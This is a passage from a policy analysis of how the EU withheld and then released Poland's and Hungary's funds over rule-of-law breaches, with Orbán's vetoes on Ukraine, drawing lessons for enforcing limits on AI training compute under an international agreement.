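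The Commission adopted the two decisions on 29 February. They opened the way to €59.8 billion from the recovery fund and €76.5 billion in cohesion and other funds. The European Commission's *Poland's efforts to restore rule of law pave the way* (2024) gives the total as up to €137 billion. The first €6.3 billion arrived in April, and the rest was to follow as Poland met further milestones and claimed reimbursement for its spending.

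### What the Commission accepted as proof

Poland's parliament had passed no new laws on the courts by then, so the European Commission had to rely on other evidence. Much of the evidence in its *Positive preliminary assessment of the satisfactory fulfilment of milestones and targets* (2024) predated Tusk's government.

The Commission found that the new chamber had none of the features that had led the EU Court to condemn the old one, such as special pay, a separate budget and the rule that every member be newly appointed. Four of the new chamber's 11 judges had the kind of flawed appointment that the Court had objected to in another case, but the Commission treated that as a problem for individual panels rather than the whole chamber. This part of the case is reasonably solid, but all of it had been true since Law and Justice set up the chamber in 2022.

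The evidence that judges no longer risked punishment was thinner. The offences introduced in 2019 were still law. The Commission relied on the EU Court's ruling of June 2023, which obliged Polish courts to disregard them, and on a sentence in Bodnar's plan promising that judges faced no risk for applying EU law. It called that sentence a "firm and unconditional statement" on which judges were entitled to rely. Bodnar's order also provided for special officers to take over such cases from his predecessor's appointees and drop the charges. These assurances depended on the minister, and a successor could withdraw the order in a day.

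The Commission also admitted that the Act of 2022, read literally, let a court exclude a judge only if the judge's appointment, later conduct and likely effect on the outcome all counted against them. But a Supreme Court panel had found in October 2023 that a sufficiently flawed appointment was enough on its own, and the Commission accepted that reading. No such check was possible in some urgent cases, which the Commission called a "minimal" deviation. Poland promised to monitor the practice and correct it if necessary.

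Bodnar issued his order two months after Poland submitted its request. If the Council's rule about the law in force on the date of the request survived the plan's revision in December 2023, the order came too late to count. In February 2024 the Commission described the deadline more loosely, saying that Poland had to meet the super milestones before any payment.

### Two accusations and a defence

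Critics on the right accused the EU of double standards for releasing the money. MCC, a Hungarian college that Orbán's government endowed, questioned whether the EU had withheld it out of concern for judicial independence or for political reasons. Brussels Signal noted in *EC to unblock Polish EU funds despite lack of legislative progress* (2024) that von der Leyen had called Tusk's reforms sufficient even though President Duda was almost certain to block the bills.

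Daniel Freund, a German Green member of the European Parliament who had pressed for tough action against both countries, also objected. His *Commission releases 137bn Euros for Poland* (2024) praises the new government but warns that the EU now seemed to be paying for promises of reform, and that Orbán would feel vindicated. Freund wanted the money released in stages as Poland carried out its reforms, which would have let Tusk's government put pressure on President Duda. *‘Unfreezing’ EU Funds at a Whim?* adds the legal objection that the rules require the Commission to assess reforms a state has already completed. It calls the release a gamble that the Commission lost in June 2025, when Karol Nawrocki won the presidency with 50.9% of the vote and the repair of the courts remained stalled.

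The Commission replied that Poland had met the conditions as written. In questions and answers reprinted by EUbusiness, it explained that the milestones covered only "important aspects" of judicial independence, mainly the disciplining of judges. It said the action plan dealt with the rest under the Article 7 procedure, which the Commission closed three months later. The Commission also kept the right to stop reimbursing Poland if the country broke the Charter condition again, and before each recovery payment it checks that Poland has not reversed earlier reforms.

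For the recovery fund this defence mostly holds. Poland did not have to reform the National Council or the Tribunal to get paid, because the milestones did not require it. The Commission gave up that leverage in June 2022, when it was negotiating with Law and Justice. The release of the larger sum, €76.5 billion, is harder to defend, because its condition was respect for the Charter. The Commission could have found that Polish courts still fell short of the Charter even though Poland had met its milestones. Instead it accepted the same disciplinary reform, along with a new complaints procedure and officials to monitor the spending.

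The charge of double standards is only partly fair. The same law can work differently under different ministers, and a promise to obey the EU Court was more credible from Tusk than from Mateusz Morawiecki, who had asked the Tribunal to rule against it. Law and Justice could also have forced the Commission to decide by submitting a payment request, but it evidently did not think its own Act was enough, since it passed a second bill. Yet the milestones required a reform that had entered into force, and that test should have the same result whoever is in office. Nobody took the question to court. Parliament sued the following month over Hungary's money but not Poland's.

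Freund's plan might not have worked on Duda either, since he had already sent the 2023 bill to the Tribunal when his own party needed the money. Withholding everything would have punished a government for a veto it could not override. Paying in stages would still have kept some pressure on ministers to do what was in their power, but the later payments depended on other matters. *EU delivers €7.9 billion to Poland, but funds hinge on reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists 88 new trams among the measures behind October's instalment. In November the Commission found that Poland had met 76 of the 77 milestones for its last payment, of €12.7 billion, and had missed one on ports for offshore wind farms (*EU okays €12.7b for Poland but funds at risk over wind targets*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

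### When to lift a sanction

An AI agreement could face the same situation. Suppose the members stop selling advanced chips to a state that has trained models above the compute threshold. The government falls, and its successor promises to respect the limit but cannot yet get a law through parliament. If the members wait for the law, they may weaken the government they want to succeed, and future offenders will see little reason to start complying. If they resume sales on the promise, they cannot take the chips back if the next election brings in a government that rejects the limit.

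The members of an AI agreement should decide before anyone cheats what the offender has to do and what evidence will count. "Entry into force of a law" is easy to verify, which is why the EU used it, but it shows little about what happens in a data centre. Inspectors could check that a training run has stopped and that the operator is keeping full records of later ones. They could hardly prove that nobody has kept a copy of the finished model, so the members would also have to say how much doubt they will accept. A state that promises to comply might get a small supply of chips, under licences that expire after six months unless the inspectors report that it has kept its promise. Someone other than the governments that want to sell the chips should make that judgement and give written reasons that any member can challenge.

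## Hungary's withheld funds, 2022 to 2026

The EU withheld money from Hungary through milestones and enabling conditions, as it did from Poland, and also under the Conditionality Regulation. According to DW, Hungary could not access about €18 billion by the time Viktor Orbán lost power in April 2026. His government had gone without much of it for more than three years, and had forfeited some of it rather than make the changes required to release it. Péter Magyar's government then met nearly all the conditions in under five months, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the withheld money and how much to the voters.

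### What the Commission has to prove

Regulation 2020/2092, known as the Conditionality Regulation, lets the EU withhold money from a state whose breaches of the rule of law endanger the EU's own budget. The Commission must identify a breach, such as a threat to judges' independence, arbitrary decisions by officials or a failure to prosecute crimes, and show that it harms the budget, or seriously risks harming it, in a sufficiently direct way. Prosecutors' failure to pursue fraud in EU-funded contracts would probably meet that test, but packing a constitutional court would not necessarily do so. The need for a direct link to the budget helps explain why the Commission used the regulation against Hungary and not Poland.

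Any sanction must be proportionate to the risk, and the Commission may use the regulation only if no other EU procedure would protect the budget better. The sanctioned state must still pay the students, farmers and firms that were relying on EU money, from its own funds if necessary.

The Commission opens the procedure with a written notification, and the state has one to three months to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Commission tells the state what measures it plans to propose to the Council and gives it a month to comment. Ministers can change the proposal and have one month, or three in exceptional circumstances, to decide by qualified majority. The accused state may vote, but it needs enough allies to form a blocking minority. It can also notify the Commission of remedies at any time and ask for the measures to end, which again takes a Commission proposal and a qualified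 majority.

The Commission's original proposal, from May 2018, was stronger. It used a reversed vote, like the one the EU has for euro countries' deficits. During the negotiations, governments replaced this with an ordinary vote and narrowed the grounds from general deficiencies in the rule of law to breaches with a direct link to the budget.

### Four years from proposal to first use

Hungary and Poland could not block the regulation, because the Council could adopt it by qualified majority. But the EU's next seven-year budget and its pandemic recovery fund, together worth about €1.8 trillion, needed unanimity, and in November 2020 the two governments refused to approve them while the regulation was under consideration. Other governments badly wanted the money, and some began to discuss a recovery fund for the other 25 states.

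The leaders settled the dispute at a summit on 10 and 11 December. They did not change the text of the regulation, but declared that the Commission should write guidelines before using it, and should not finish them until the Court of Justice had ruled on any legal challenge. Hungary and Poland challenged the regulation on 11 March 2021. The leaders have no power to legislate, and lawyers dispute whether their declaration had any legal force, but the Commission followed it. Parliament objected in two resolutions and sued the Commission that October for failing to act.

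Hungary and Poland argued that the EU had no legal basis for the regulation and was using it to get around Article 7. The Court rejected both arguments on 16 February 2022. It reasoned that the regulation protects the budget, and that Article 7 is not the only way the EU may defend the rule of law.

By then the regulation had been in force for more than a year without being used, and Hungary was about to vote. Orbán won his fourth consecutive two-thirds majority on 3 April. Two days later Ursula von der Leyen announced that the Commission would start the procedure, which it did on 27 April. The declaration had delayed the procedure until after the election, and both Orbán and the Polish government could gain from the court case without winning it.

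### The suspension of December 2022

Over the summer Hungary offered 17 remedies, including a new Integrity Authority to look for corruption in EU-funded projects. On 18 September the Commission proposed suspending about €7.5 billion. In the press release, *EU budget*, budget commissioner Johannes Hahn called the decision "a clear demonstration of the Commission's resolve". But the Commission gave Hungary two more months to carry out its promises. On 30 November it concluded that the government had not delivered the central ones.

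Ministers adopted the measures on 15 December 2022 but cut the sum to €6.3 billion, crediting Hungary for the remedies it had partly carried out. Bargaining probably also played a part, since Hungary lifted vetoes on other EU decisions that week.

The suspension applied to 55% of the budgetary commitments (the EU's promises of funding) in three cohesion programmes for 2021 to 2027. Ministers also barred the Commission from signing new funding contracts with Hungary's "public interest trusts". Orbán's government had transferred most of the country's universities and large amounts of property to these foundations, and senior Fidesz politicians sat on their boards. The ban kept the universities out of new projects under Erasmus+, the EU's student exchange programme, and Horizon Europe, its research fund.

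The Council approved Hungary's recovery plan on the same day, with 27 "super milestones" attached. Some repeated the remedies required under the regulation, as the European Commission's *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches of the principles* explains, so the government had to fix the same problems to get either sum. The Charter condition also blocked cohesion money. The Commission partly lifted this block a year later, as Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reports, but withheld smaller sums over academic freedom, asylum and the law on LGBT content.

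### What Orbán did without the money

Orbán's government made some changes in response to the freeze. It set up the Integrity Authority in late 2022, several ministers left the boards of the trusts in early 2023, and in May 2023 parliament gave a council of judges more say over how the courts are run. These were the easiest changes for the government to make, and it did less after that.

In December 2024 the Hungarian government notified the European Commission of a new law on conflicts of interest in the trusts. The Commission found the law inadequate and spelled out what would be enough. It also recorded that in two years Hungary had notified no remedy for the problems with procurement, prosecution and corruption that led to the suspension of the €6.3 billion.

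The Integrity Authority lacked the power to force other bodies to act, and in January 2025 investigators searched its president's home and office over an alleged abuse of office. By February 2026 Hungary shared last place in the EU with Bulgaria in Transparency International's corruption index, which is based on surveys of experts and business people. It was Hungary's fourth year in a row at the bottom and its lowest score ever, according to Wahl. Perceptions are a crude measure of corruption, but the index shows no sign that withholding the money had reduced it.

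Hungary meanwhile began to lose the suspended money permanently. Under the regulation, money suspended for a budget year lapses if the Council has not lifted the suspension within two years of the end of that budget year. Hungary lost a little over €1 billion in this way at the end of 2024, and the next year's share lapsed at the end of 2025. Spread over the six budget years from 2022 to 2027, the €6.3 billion suspended comes to €1.05 billion a year, so losing two years' shares leaves €4.2 billion, the amount the Council released in 2026. A third share would have lapsed eleven weeks after that decision.

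Orbán could bear this partly because Hungary still received farm subsidies, payments for projects from the previous budget and the cohesion money released in 2023. In 2024 his government borrowed €1 billion from Chinese state banks. He also expected to recover the withheld money by other means, and in July 2025 he said Hungary would not approve the EU's next long-term budget until it had received the rest of its funds.

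The government made a small, late change of course. On 26 February 2026, less than seven weeks before the election, Portfolio reported that the government was quietly adapting to Brussels' expectations and had published draft changes affecting the recovery and cohesion funds. On the same day Tibor Navracsics, the minister handling EU funds, said the government would not discuss the frozen money until after the election. Fidesz had polled poorly for over a year, and the recovery fund had six months left to run.

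### Magyar's four months

Tisza won the election on 12 April 2026 with 141 seats. Within a week, Commission officials were in Budapest for talks with Magyar's team, according to *Hungary's 'second return to Europe' is a boost for EU project* (Botsford, 2026). Magyar could not wait until summer, because Hungary would permanently lose any recovery money it had not earned by 31 August.

Magyar took office on 9 May and reached an agreement with von der Leyen on 29 May, covering up to €16.4 billion: €10 billion from the recovery fund, €4.2 billion suspended under the Conditionality Regulation, and €2.2 billion in cohesion money blocked over academic freedom. According to *Statement by President von der Leyen with Hungarian Prime Minister Magyar*, Hungary promised in return to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget and which Orbán had always refused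 to join. Hungary also promised to strengthen the Integrity Authority, revise its procurement law and phase out the trusts.

The agreement set the conditions for payment but did not guarantee it. EU officials told Gaal (2026), in *What Hungary must do to receive EU funds frozen under Orban*, that Hungary would get no recovery money if it missed even one of the 27 super milestones. However, the two sides had dropped pension and tax changes from the list because Hungary could not make them in time, and one official said the talks had lasted longer to ensure that Hungary could meet everything left on the list by the deadline.

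On 9 June Hungary submitted a new recovery plan. A state can replace its plan only if "objective circumstances" have made the old one unachievable. Hungary cited energy prices, geopolitical shifts and delays, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision amending the Implementing Decision of 15 December 2022* (2026). The official reasons omit the obvious one, that the previous government had failed to meet the conditions for three and a half years. Finance ministers approved the new plan on 10 July. Orbán's government had accepted the same 27 conditions but never met many of them, according to Népszava's *Jóváhagyták a magyar helyreállítási tervet, lehívható a 3600 milliárd forint uniós forrás* (2026).

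Some of the required changes affected practices central to how Fidesz had governed. Hungary had to let courts review prosecutors' decisions to drop corruption cases, give the Integrity Authority the power to step in when other authorities failed to act, and end public bodies' right, introduced in 2019, to challenge final court judgments before the Constitutional Court.

On 31 August David Vitézy, the minister for transport and investment, announced that Hungary had met every milestone and passed more than 100 pieces of legislation in the process, according to Xinhua's *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds* (2026). The government gave notice of its remedies under the Conditionality Regulation on 9 September. The Commission proposed lifting the measures on 23 September, and ministers approved the proposal on 13 October, ten days before their deadline.

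| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of the regulation to adoption | May 2018 to December 2020 | 31 |
| Entry into force to first use | January 2021 to April 2022 | 16 |
| Opening of the Hungarian case to suspension | April to December 2022 | 8 |
| Suspension to Orbán's election defeat | December 2022 to April 2026 | 40 |
| Suspension to remedies the Commission accepted | December 2022 to September 2026 | 45 |
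| Magyar taking office to the lifting of the measures | May to October 2026 | 5 |

### Whether the Commission checked enough

Several lawyers had urged the Commission not to hurry. John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele argued in May that it had released Poland's money too fast, and that Hungary should get its funds only once the new laws were in force and officials were applying them. Gábor Spuller, a legal adviser, warned in June that checking whether the violations had stopped was not enough, because rebuilding independent institutions mattered just as much (Wahl summarises both articles).

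The reforms behind the release of Hungary's funds are harder to reverse than those behind Poland's. Tisza's two-thirds majority let it pass laws and amend the constitution, while Donald Tusk's government could offer only ministerial orders and promises. The Commission confirmed Hungary's entry to the European Public Prosecutor's Office on 10 July, and a later minister could not undo that by order alone.

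In its annual report on the rule of law, published on 17 July, the Commission still criticised Hungary for its low rate of prosecutions and final judgments in high-level corruption cases. Less than ten weeks later, it concluded that Hungary had dealt with the shortcomings identified in 2022, including in the effectiveness of prosecutors, according to Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026). Prosecutors cannot have built up much of a record in that time, so the Commission must have relied mainly on the new rules and on trust in the people applying them.

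The deadline also affected how Hungary made its laws. Julia Pocze, a legal expert at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Gaal that Tisza had promised proper debate and public consultation but would not have time for them. The EU had criticized Orbán for rushing laws through parliament, and its own timetable gave his successor a reason to do the same.

### How much Hungary has been paid

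Hungary had received barely 9% of its recovery money by July 2026, according to *Tényleg hazahozható mind a 10 milliárd euró?* (Sarkadi-Illyés, 2026). Orbán's government had received that share as an advance for energy projects, and, as in Poland, the advance did not depend on meeting the milestones. Orbán's government never submitted a payment request, and Magyar's government submitted Hungary's only one, for up to €10 billion, on 30 September.

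On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 milestones and targets and only partly met the other, an interim report evaluating its tax rules. If Hungary does not fully meet it, the Commission will reduce the payment in proportion (The Brussels Times' *Hungary's €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*, 2026). Sources told Euronews they expected the reduction to be "minimal" (*EU Commission partially clears Hungary's €10bn recovery fund payment*, 2026).

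By early December there was no report that the money had arrived, but it was not yet due, because a committee of national officials had four weeks from 20 November to give its opinion. Most of the money should arrive by 31 December, according to Vajdaság MA's *Közel tízmilliárd eurónyi uniós forrást hagyott jóvá az Európai Bizottság Magyarországnak* (2026). An economist interviewed in RTL.hu's *A kormány szerint teljesítették az uniós pénzek feltételeit* (2026) expected the economic benefits to begin in 2027.

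The €4.2 billion will take longer still to reach Hungary. The Council's decision of 13 October restored the EU's commitments, but Hungary now has to spend money on eligible projects and then claim it back, which it can do until the end of the decade. Universities could rejoin Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe in spring 2027, once Hungary has concluded the necessary agreements, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). By then, their students and researchers, who had no say in who sat on the boards, will have been shut out of new projects for more than four years.

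### The size of the loss

The €16.4 billion agreed in May is about 8% of Hungary's annual GDP, which is a little over €200 billion. Gaal's figure of about 14% is too high. About €3.5 billion of the money is loans.

The €18 billion frozen when Orbán lost power came to about 9% of one year's national income. Spread over the seven years of the EU budget, that is roughly €2.6 billion a year, or 1.3% of national income and about 2.5% of public spending. The money frozen under the Conditionality Regulation alone came to less than 0.5% of national income a year. The daily fine over asylum costs Hungary about 0.18% of national income a year.

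Losing 1.3% of national income each year is serious, especially for a government that was running large deficits and paying high interest on its debt. But the loss is about the size of a mild economic slowdown, and voters notice it only through its effects, such as an unrepaired railway, which a government can blame on Brussels, the war in Ukraine or its predecessors. The irreversible part of the loss, the €2.1 billion that lapsed, was about €220 per Hungarian over two years.

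### Whether the money worked

The best evidence that withholding the funds influenced Hungary comes from 2026. Within a few months, Magyar's government passed reforms that Hungary had put off for years, most of which the EU had asked for. His party, Tisza, had campaigned on recovering the money, so a vote for it was partly a vote to meet the EU's conditions. The government also moved fastest on reforms tied to money and a deadline. By December it had passed the anti-corruption laws but had neither ended the breach of asylum law nor repealed all of the law on LGBT content, on which von der Leyen had said in May that "more steps will have to be taken".

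That comparison is flawed because fighting corruption is popular in Hungary and letting in more asylum seekers is not, so Magyar would probably have tackled corruption first even with no money at stake. He also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which the EU had not required, so it is hard to credit the freeze for that step. The money most likely affected the timing and details of reforms that Tisza wanted anyway.

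The evidence on Orbán's government is less favourable. The government spent 40 months under the suspension and for most of that time offered nothing on the main complaints. Losing the first billion at the end of 2024 did not change its conduct, and it let a second billion lapse a year later. Most of the concessions it made in 2022 and 2023 left its control of contracts and prosecutors intact. The Commission had also been holding up Hungary's recovery plan for almost a year when Fidesz won 54% of the vote in April 2022, its best result ever.

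So if the freeze worked on Orbán at all, it worked by helping to remove him from office. Hungary's economy grew by less than 1% a year in his last three years, and the freeze must have contributed to that, since the missing funds would have paid for roads, railways and renovation. If each lost euro of spending reduced output by about a euro, the freeze could have reduced Hungary's output by up to 1%, which is noticeable at that rate of growth, though the government covered some of the gap by borrowing.

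But voters had plenty of other reasons. Inflation passed 25% in early 2023, the highest in the EU. In February 2024 it emerged that President Katalin Novák, an Orbán ally, had pardoned a man who had helped to cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Novák resigned, and Judit Varga, who had countersigned the pardon as justice minister, gave up her seat in parliament. Magyar, Varga's former husband and a Fidesz insider until then, turned publicly against the party. That June, Tisza won about 30% of the vote in the European elections. Before the 2026 election, pollsters usually found that voters' main concerns were living costs and healthcare, well ahead of anything to do with Brussels.

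Polls of this kind can't settle the matter. Someone angry about a run-down hospital may be complaining partly about missing EU money without knowing it, and someone who names corruption may have learned of it from the dispute with the Commission. The freeze also let Magyar promise something Orbán could not, that a large sum would arrive if people voted for a change. That promise may have mattered more than the economic damage, but nobody can know how the election would have gone without the freeze.

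Earlier cases follow a similar pattern. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first round of membership talks because its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, was abusing his power. Mečiar did not change, but the opposition won a majority in 1998, partly by promising to put Slovakia back on course for membership, and the country joined the EU with its neighbours in 2004. In 2003 Frank Schimmelfennig, Stefan Engert and Heiko Knobel compared Slovakia with Latvia and Turkey. They found that EU pressure worked when membership was a credible prospect and complying did not do the government too much political harm at home. The EU was asking Mečiar, as it later asked Orbán, to follow rules that limited his own power.

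Slovakia, Poland and Hungary all changed course after an election, but three cases are too few to show that outside pressure decided any of the outcomes. In each case, the opposition could offer voters a reward that the EU was clearly ready to give. An opposition can do this only if the government can lose an election and the reward is still available when the vote takes place. If Hungary had voted in October 2026 instead of April, the €10 billion would no longer have been available.

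### A loss that the government expects to survive

The EU's experience with Hungary shows a gap in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's model, which treats the gain from cheating as a one-off that a long punishment can outweigh. Orbán's party, Fidesz, gained every year from controlling contracts and prosecutors, and lost every year from the freeze. If the yearly gain *g* is larger than the yearly loss *l*, more years increase both totals in the same proportion, so the government has no more reason to give way in the tenth year than in the first.

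A lasting loss can still matter if it threatens the government's hold on office. Let *V* be the value of staying in power and *q* the amount by which the loss raises the yearly chance of losing power. Giving way then makes sense when *l* + *qV* is greater than *g*. If staying in power is worth ten times the yearly gain, a loss that adds ten percentage points to the risk of defeat is enough by itself. A government that feels safe will assume *q* is close to zero, as Orbán apparently did until 2024. By the time it sees the danger, giving way may be riskier than accepting the loss, because independent prosecutors might also end its time in power.

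A state might gain from breaking a compute threshold in either way. A single AI system that gave it a lasting military lead would be closer to the one-off gain in the original model. A long punishment would then count for more, but only if the government believed that the punishment would last and that the system could not help it escape. A steady advantage for the state's AI companies would be more like Orbán's contracts, and from the start the yearly loss would have to exceed the yearly gain.

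Hungary's loss of 1.3% of national income a year did not change Orbán's mind. Iran's economy shrank by about 7% in 2012, after the EU banned imports of its oil and the United States cut off much of its banking. Three years later, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme under the same supreme leader. Iranians had by then elected a president who promised relief from the sanctions, so that case also involved an election. A loss somewhere between 1.3% and 7% may be large enough to change a secure government's mind. But few states could impose a 7% loss on the United States or China, and any that tried would bear much of the damage themselves.

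## Hungary's vetoes on Ukraine and the release of its funds

Hungary is too small to do its partners much economic harm, but after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 they repeatedly needed its consent for sanctions, aid to Ukraine and steps towards Ukraine's EU membership. Orbán could therefore respond to the freezing of Hungary's EU funds by withholding that consent, much as he had held up the EU budget in 2020. In December 2022, while ministers were deciding how much of Hungary's funding to suspend, Hungary was blocking the guarantee for an €18 billion loan to Ukraine. It lifted its block in the same week that ministers cut the suspension to €6.3 billion.

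### The €10.2 billion of December 2023

EU leaders met on 14 December 2023 to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine and whether to revise the EU budget to give Ukraine €50 billion. Both decisions needed Hungary's agreement. Two days earlier, Orbán's political director, Balázs Orbán (no relation), had said that Hungary wanted the roughly €30 billion of EU money it was waiting for in return for agreeing to the €50 billion. On 13 December the Commission unblocked €10.2 billion of Hungary's money.

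The Commission justified its decision on the grounds that Hungary now met the conditions on judicial independence, one of the four areas in which it had fallen short of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Hungary's parliament had passed a judicial reform in May 2023, and in July the government asked the Commission to assess it. The Commission had 90 days, but the count paused whenever it sent Hungary a question. By December the Commission had almost no time left, according to Portfolio. One of the last changes it wanted was a system for assigning cases at the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, without human interference. Hungary published the final legislation in its official gazette on 13 December and notified Brussels early that afternoon. The Commission confirmed its decision shortly after 17:30.

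At the summit the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, suggested that Orbán leave the room. He did, and the other 26 leaders agreed to open talks with Ukraine. A few hours later Orbán vetoed the €50 billion. He told Hungarian radio the next morning that Hungary would have about 75 more chances to stop Ukraine's accession and could use the budget revision to demand all of its money.

Many members of the European Parliament suspected that the Commission had paid for Orbán's cooperation. The Commission insisted that it had acted "in full compliance with EU law" (De La Feld, 2024, *European Parliament will take the Eu Commission to court*). The timing and the amount partly support the Commission, because the 90 days were running out anyway and Hungary got only a third of what it had demanded. But if the Commission had not needed Orbán's consent that week, it could have paused the 90-day period again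 by asking another question. The leaders of Parliament's four main political groups had asked it to make no payments before 10 January, when the membership of Hungary's new judicial council was still unknown.

### Parliament's lawsuit

Parliament sued the Commission on 25 March 2024 (case C-225/24). It argued that the Commission had misjudged the reforms, failed to give reasons and misused its powers, which in EU law means using a power mainly for a purpose other than the stated one.

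Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on 12 February 2026 to annul the decision, according to the Court's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026). In her view, the Commission can choose the conditions but cannot release money until the state has met each one, with the reforms in force and officials applying them. She found that the Commission had released the money before that point without explaining why. She also found that it had not properly assessed the changes at the Kúria, the appointment of Constitutional Court judges, the freedom of Hungarian judges to refer questions to the Court of Justice, or other Hungarian legislation that could undo the reforms.

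Ćapeta also argued that the Commission had to explain its decision to EU citizens as well as to Hungary, because it was spending public money. The Commission had not published the decision, as eucrim's *AG* (2026) notes. But she rejected Parliament's claim that the Commission had misused its powers, because Parliament had not substantiated it. Her recommendation therefore did not depend on whether the money was a bribe, the question that had made the case famous.

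The judges usually follow such advice but do not have to. eucrim's *Case C-225/24* still listed no judgment in August 2026, and none appears to have followed since. Daily News Hungary's *Orbán calls repayment ‘absurd’* reports that Hungary has already received the money. Portfolio had expected the Commission to pay it out over several years as Hungary submitted invoices, so some of it may still be unclaimed. An annulment would now affect Magyar's government, which has passed much broader reforms. The Commission could probably adopt a new decision with better reasons, but it is less clear what would happen to money already spent.

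The release of Poland's money would also have been hard to justify under Ćapeta's test, because the Commission accepted a minister's order and a promise as evidence that Poland met the same Charter condition. That decision stands because EU law's two-month deadline for challenging it has passed.

### Four later vetoes

| What Hungary blocked | When | What ended the veto |
|---|---|---|
| €50 billion for Ukraine | December 2023 to 1 February 2024 | Pressure from the other leaders, a plan to pay without Hungary and a small concession |
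| €6.6 billion in arms reimbursements | About two years, to June 2026 | Hungary's change of government |
| First stage of Ukraine's accession talks | July 2024 to 3 June 2026 | The change of government and a deal on minority rights |
| €90 billion loan to Ukraine | February to 23 April 2026 | The repair of an oil pipeline, after Orbán had lost the election |

The veto on the €50 billion lasted seven weeks. Orbán wanted the leaders to approve the money again each year, which would have given him a new veto each time. The other leaders prepared to pay Ukraine without Hungary, and some talked about using Article 7. Days before they met again, the Financial Times reported on a paper by EU officials that described how a public threat to cut off Hungary's funds for good could scare investors and weaken its currency. The officials said the paper was background, not a plan. On 1 February 2024 Orbán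 accepted the €50 billion without getting the rest of Hungary's frozen EU funds. In return, the leaders agreed to a yearly debate without a vote, and a review after two years if they asked for one.

The arms money comes from the European Peace Facility, a fund outside the EU budget that reimburses governments for about 40% of the cost of the weapons they give Ukraine. Hungary first blocked a payment of €500 million in May 2023, because Ukraine had put OTP, Hungary's largest bank, on a list of "sponsors of war". Ukraine removed it that autumn, but Hungary kept blocking the fund. On 1 June 2026 Magyar's government dropped its opposition to a first payment of €6.6 billion, with more of the backlog to follow, according to Euromaidan Press' *Hungary unblocks $7.7 billion in EU arms payments*.

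The governments that had sent the weapons did not get their money back immediately. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, asked whether some of the money could buy new arms for Ukraine instead (Arab News, *EU debates using 6.6-bn-euro Ukraine arms fund as Hungary lifts veto*). In September, governments were still negotiating how to divide it (Euractiv, *Avoirs russes gelés*, 2026).

The accession talks formally opened in June 2024, but Hungary then blocked them from moving to the first cluster, a group of subjects that includes the courts and human rights. Moldova had to wait too, because the EU was handling the two applications together. Orbán's stated grievance was the treatment of about 100,000 ethnic Hungarians in western Ukraine, where language laws had restricted teaching in Hungarian. The grievance had support across Hungarian politics, and Magyar also made his consent depend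 on it. Magyar said that after three weeks of talks Ukraine had agreed to give minority schools a special status and to allow Hungarian in public offices in towns where minorities exceed 10% of the population.

Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Taras Kachka, said in late May that his country was offering Magyar what it had offered Orbán (Liboreiro, Vakulina and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the deal that lifted Hungary's veto on Ukraine's EU accession*). If that is right, Orbán could have had a deal on minority rights and preferred to keep the veto. Hungary can still block any later stage of Ukraine's accession. Magyar opposes fast-track membership and promises a binding referendum if Ukraine completes the talks (Liboreiro, Bertuzzi and Zsiros, *Hungary lifts veto on Ukraine's EU accession, ending two-year deadlock*).

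The veto on the €90 billion loan angered other leaders most, because Orbán had approved the loan in December 2025 after they excused Hungary from paying for it. In January 2026 damage to the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil across Ukraine, cut off deliveries to Hungary and Slovakia. Orbán made the dispute a theme of his election campaign and vetoed the loan in February. Hungary and Slovakia also held up a package of sanctions against Russia, according to Michigan Public's *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026). The EU approved both on 23 April, two days after Ukraine announced that it had repaired the pipeline. Orbán was still in office but had lost the election eleven days earlier. He may have given way because he had got his oil or because his campaign was over.

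Hungary openly used only the first of these vetoes to demand its frozen money. Orbán had other reasons to obstruct aid to Ukraine, including cheap Russian oil and an electorate wary of the war, and he might have used the veto even if the EU had not withheld any money. If he was trying to get the rest of the money, the vetoes failed. He obstructed Ukraine's accession and the arms fund for about two years after the 2023 release, and the Commission made no comparable release in that time.

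### Whether the 2026 release was a trade

Magyar and Ursula von der Leyen reached an agreement on releasing €16.4 billion of Hungary's funds on Friday 29 May 2026. Hungary dropped its veto on the arms money on Monday 1 June and its veto on the accession talks on Wednesday 3 June. At their press conference on 29 May, Magyar and von der Leyen denied that the funds depended on the accession veto. A senior diplomat told Liboreiro and colleagues that unfreezing the funds had helped.

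The denial is more believable than the Commission's in 2023. Magyar had promised voters better relations with Ukraine, and he still held out for the deal on minority rights. Hungary also gave up its vetoes months before it could claim any of the money, which depended on published milestones unrelated to Ukraine. An informal understanding is still possible. Magyar is willing to use a veto to recover money, since he has cited the unanimity rule for the next long-term budget as a reason to expect a refund of the asylum fine.

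### Ways around a veto

The other governments tried several ways to act without Hungary's consent. The simplest was to publish statements without Hungary. From March 2025, 26 of the 27 leaders endorsed texts on Ukraine in place of the usual joint conclusions. Such a statement gives the Commission a political signal, and ministers can act on it wherever a qualified majority is enough. It has no legal force where the treaties require unanimity, so the 26 leaders could declare Ukraine ready for the next stage of the talks but could not open that stage.

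In one case the other member states excluded Hungary from a vote. In May 2024 ministers decided to spend the profits from frozen Russian assets on arms for Ukraine. On the decision allocating the money, Hungary chose a "constructive abstention", which lets a state stand aside without blocking the others. A month later the committee that runs the European Peace Facility ruled that, by abstaining, Hungary had lost its vote on how to spend the first instalment, about €1.4 billion.

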